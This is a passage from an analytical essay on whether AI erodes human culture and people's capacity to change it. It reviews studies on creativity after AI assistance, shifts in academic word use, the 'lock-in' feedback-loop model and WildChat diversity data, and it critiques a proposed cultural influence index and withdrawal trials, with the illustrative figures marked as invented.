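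A much larger experiment reproduced the result only in part. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, gave 460 people three rounds of the same kind of task, with objects such as a tire or a shoe. Some worked alone, some saw seven ready-made ideas from the model GPT-4o in each round, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas of their own. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone did another round alone. People who had seen strategies now had less original and more similar ideas than those who had never had AI. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear difference on either measure, although that kind of help is closer to asking ChatGPT for answers.

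This also complicates a hopeful result from the fraction experiments. In the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. This doesn't show that AI should give hints, because people chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may have been the ones who wanted to learn. Kumar and colleagues assigned the help at random. In their second experiment, 640 people had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received guidance but no answers later scored about 11 percentage points lower than those who had worked without AI. Both results could be true if hints help only people who want them.

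Similarity of ideas describes the state of a culture. It affects people's ability to change that culture only indirectly, because people who all think of the same alternatives have fewer to compare. A town whose residents had rather similar ideas could still vote to remove the AI companions.

### When people notice, and when they forget

People have partly reversed one change in academic writing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal" became much more common in research papers, as researchers pointed out in March and April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted to a preprint server between 2018 and 2024. They found that the words researchers had singled out began to appear less often in April 2024.

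Another possible explanation for the drop is that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, used those words less than earlier models did. Geng and Trotta reply that a drop caused by GPT-4o would have come later. Their timing argument is good, but it can't rule out smaller changes to the older models in the same weeks.

Writers seem to have kept using AI while avoiding the words known to be signs of it. "Significant" and "additionally" went on rising through the end of 2024, while "is" and "are" went on falling. These are ordinary words that don't arouse suspicion. The paper that flagged "significant" had also been cited only 11 times, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that made the other words infamous. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) adds that the marked words increasingly appear together. The correlation between "underscore"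 and "pivotal" in the same paper rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024, as it would if one source were supplying both. This is compatible with the decline in marked words, because a word can be far above its old level for the year and still be falling month by month.

Word counts measure the state of a culture, but the episode also gives some evidence of its capacity to correct itself. Thousands of writers noticed a change, judged it embarrassing and corrected it within weeks, with no one in charge. The words they corrected were rare enough to stand out and easy to replace, and they missed the larger drift in common words.

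A change can also disappear without anybody noticing. In *Hybrid social learning in human–algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) had chains of people solve a planning puzzle, with each person able to learn from the one before. In some chains, an algorithm that tended to solve the puzzle differently from the human players took one of the places. The person right after it did better than usual, but the improvement was soon lost further down the chain. The human players' own biases seem to have displaced the algorithm's solution.

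A solution that people had to remember has long lasted only if it suited them, whether or not it was good, and in this experiment the better solution was lost. That happened only because the algorithm appeared once and then left. If an AI system taught every person in the chain, none of them would need to remember the solution. The experiment therefore shows that a change introduced by AI can fade quickly among people who learn from one another, but AI tutors and companions would replace that kind of learning.

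Artists have resisted more openly. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese platforms for visual art. Creators became less active on Lofter when it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom when it banned AI-made artwork. Creators evidently cared about these changes and had other platforms to use. But activity is again a state, and the platform's owner made the decision in both cases. To learn about capacity, we would want to know whether Lofter's artists could have got the generator removed.

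### The lock-in hypothesis

None of these studies covers the process that worries people most, in which AI systems learn from people who have already learned from AI systems. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly shift. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation, and records of how people used ChatGPT. They use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of a belief, a narrower sense than in MacAskill's essays.

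In the model, a hundred users and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown number, say the average rainfall in a remote valley. Each user keeps taking measurements, with some error, and reports an estimate and their confidence in it to the AI. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which each user blends with their own measurements. The users treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports. So they count their own opinions twice and report more confidence than they should, and the AI passes this overconfidence on to everyone.

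The effect of this double counting depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means "as trustworthy as my own". With N − 1 users, each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the truth, however long it keeps measuring. If the product is 1 or less, the group does reach the truth. With a hundred users, the product reaches 1 when both weights are only 0.1.

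The paper's definition of lock-in includes the word "irreversible", but in its basic model lock-in lasts only as long as trust stays high. If the product is 1.1 for a hundred round trips, recycled confidence grows nearly 14,000-fold. If the users then become suspicious and the product drops to 0.9, the old confidence shrinks by a tenth on each trip and returns to its starting level after about 90 trips, by which time the new measurements count again. The model has no hysteresis, because the threshold is the same in both directions. But it gives the users no reason to become suspicious, since every announcement agrees with what they already believe. It describes how a state becomes entrenched among people who are assumed to be unable to revise whom they trust.

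Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both a hundred people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and told everyone the result. On each of four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, the simulated people's opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions started balanced around the middle and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the same model played every part, was told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence. The convergence may therefore reflect how readily that model yields to a summary as much as how people would behave.

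The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had over a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT. The team removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts from what people typed, and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They then selected the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morals, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree, and ranges from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if they are unrelated.

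They report sudden but sustained drops in diversity after new versions of GPT. More exactly, they tested for a bend in the trend on the day the site switched versions. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could examine. Other measures mostly agreed, but one showed the opposite for the last GPT-3.5 version. Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

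To check whether individual users had changed, rather than just the mix of users, the team followed the most active 1% and controlled for user identity, date, language and other factors. The estimates showed all six measures of diversity falling after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Several things besides a feedback loop could have changed the trend. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred and that other changes over time could have interfered. A new version differs from the old one in many ways. It may refuse more questions about politics, or answer more fully, so that users have less reason to follow up from another angle, and either would narrow what people type without any loop through the training data. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which the team thinks might partly explain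 why the two trends differ, but not why the difference is so large for values. Three dates are also very few. A good check would be to measure how often the trend changes as sharply on days when nothing happened.

Even a real drop in diversity would concern only the subjects people raise with a chatbot, which may not match what they believe. A student who asks for arguments on both sides of one question adds little diversity but may be thinking well. WildChat therefore measures only a small part of a cultural state.

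It also contains an accidental withdrawal, since GPT-4 was missing from the site from July to November. The team treated this gap as something to control for. One could ask whether regular users' messages became more varied in those months, though many of them presumably used GPT-4 elsewhere.

### An index of human influence

Governments might want to track people's influence over culture directly instead of inferring it from words and ideas. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which a country would calculate at regular intervals. The index has four parts, each scored from 0 to 1.

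| Part | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Production, P | 1 − Σ αA | A is the AI-made share of people's attention in a domain such as music, and α is the domain's weight |
| Selection, S | Σ rH ÷ Σ r | H is the share of decisions in a channel, about what people get to see, that humans meaningfully oversee, and r is the channel's reach |
| Participation, R | h ÷ (h + a) | h is the share of social time that people spend with people, and a the share they spend with AI |
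| Diversity, D | min(1, E_AI ÷ E_human) | E is entropy, a measure of variety, for AI-made and for human-made culture |

The index is the weighted sum w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D. The citizens' assemblies that Sahoo wants would choose the weights, which add up to 1. If any of the four components fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would have to show that their systems weren't to blame.

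The two towns make a fair test. Town A has AI-made stories that parents can reject, and town B has its old stories but can't change them. The scores below are invented but plausible, and are weighted equally.

| Part | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Selection | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Participation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Diversity | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Index | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Town B scores higher than town A, even though town B has lost its capacity to revise its culture and town A has kept it. Town B gets a perfect score for production because humans made every story, and for diversity because the AI leaves none of them out. Only its selection score reflects the loss, which is not visible in the total.

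Selection comes closest to measuring capacity because Sahoo defines meaningful oversight as having the authority to overrule the algorithm and doing so at some minimum rate. An editor who approves whatever the algorithm picks doesn't count, which makes this a much better test than whether a human was involved. Yet an editor who rarely overrules the algorithm because it chooses well also fails, while a censor who picks every film by hand gets a full score. The score measures whether some person is deciding, but not whether the audience could replace that person.

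A person's share of the output is also a poor guide to their influence. Someone who writes a one-page outline for an AI-written novel may shape it more than someone who polishes the last chapter. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment that places a human at different stages of a writing process otherwise run by AI, to test whether that person's influence survives the later stages. Results of this kind could help correct production shares.

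Sahoo acknowledges that the diversity score can rise when human culture becomes less diverse. Suppose people make music in eight equally popular styles and AI systems in four. Entropy is then 3 bits for the human music and 2 for the AI music, so the score is 0.67. If the AI music drives four of the human styles out of existence, both entropies are 2 and the score rises to 1. Sahoo proposes that the assemblies recalibrate the minimum score set for AI systems if human culture becomes less diverse, but a score of 1 would pass any minimum. It would be safer to always compare AI-made culture with human culture from the same early year.

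The yearly trigger would miss a slow decline. If it requires a fall of more than 5 points in twelve months, a part that falls by 4 points a year could go from 80 to 0 in twenty years without setting it off. This is a counterexample to Sahoo's claim that harm to culture couldn't spread undetected for longer than the review period if the measurements were accurate. The proposal's separate warning levels for each part would have to catch such a decline.

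The index would still be useful. People who spend nearly all their social time with AI will probably find it harder to discuss or organise anything, and a country whose scores fall in all four parts should want to know why. But the scores describe conditions that make people more or less likely to have the capacity. Finding out whether they have it requires watching them try to use it.

### Taking AI away on purpose

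A planned withdrawal trial would measure how much recovers when AI is removed. Suppose sixty schools in which most children have AI companions agree that, once a year, half of the schools will go without the companions for three months. Parents agree to the dates in advance. Researchers choose beforehand what should recover, such as how many disagreements the children settle without an adult, or how many evenings a week somebody at home tells a story. Every week they compare these figures with those from schools that never adopted the companions, and record how much of the gap has closed.

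The trial would measure whether people can still make something else when the AI is gone, and how quickly. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) calls for similar measurements of individuals. It distinguishes what AI adds to people's work while they use it from what AI takes away from their own ability to come up with ideas, and argues that most discussion focuses on the gains. The trial would apply the same distinction to groups.

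In every withdrawal experiment the researchers remove the AI, so the trial would leave out one of the hardest parts of giving it up, which is persuading one another to do so. A group might recover quickly once someone else has switched the companions off and still be unable to switch them off itself. The trial could therefore include a second stage, in which the parents at each school choose one thing to change about the companions and try to change it. Researchers would record whether the parents agreed on anything, whether the change happened, and whether it was still in place a year later. A school whose parents decided against any change could still score well if they had seriously considered one.

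Sahoo's argument that the loss makes itself hard to notice applies here too, since parents who grew up with companions may not think anything needs to recover. That is a reason to write down the measures early and keep using them, while letting later parents add their own. Withdrawal can also harm children, some of whom will miss a companion badly, and a lonely child shouldn't have to take part.

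Slower recovery might also be a sign that a threshold is near. In the landscape of hollows that illustrates hysteresis, the ball takes longer to roll back from the same push as its hollow becomes shallower, and it hardly rolls back at all just before the hollow vanishes. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Veraart and colleagues (2012) saw it in a laboratory population of cyanobacteria, which recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached the level at which the population would collapse.

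The ball's position may look nearly the same throughout, so the speed is more informative. In the invented figures below, schools depend a little more on companions every year, and each year's trial measures how much of the remaining gap closes per week.

| Year of trial | Share of the gap that closes each week | Time until half the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.1 weeks |
| 2 | 17% | 3.6 weeks |
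| 3 | 14% | 4.5 weeks |
| 4 | 10% | 6.6 weeks |
| 5 | 0% | never |

A straight line through the first four years would put the end of recovery in about year 7. The figures follow the standard mathematics of a vanishing hollow, in which the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the distance from the threshold, so it drops fastest near the threshold. Officials who waited until recovery looked alarmingly slow would have very little time left.

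The method has serious limits for culture. It assumes that there is a threshold and that people approach it gradually. A company that withdrew the last human-run service overnight would push even a stable culture into a new state, with no slowing of recovery beforehand. Recovery can also slow for ordinary reasons, such as a good teacher leaving or a winter when everybody stays indoors, and five yearly trials give only five data points. Comparison with schools that don't use companions would help to rule out causes that affect everyone. With sixty schools, researchers could also compare those that have used companions for one year with those that have used them for five, instead of waiting.

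Recovery can also keep slowing without reaching a threshold where it becomes impossible. The time needed to close half the gap might grow from four weeks to eight, then sixteen. Parents don't need to know whether such a threshold exists before acting, because a school that takes sixteen weeks to recover what it once recovered in four already has a reason to use its companions less.
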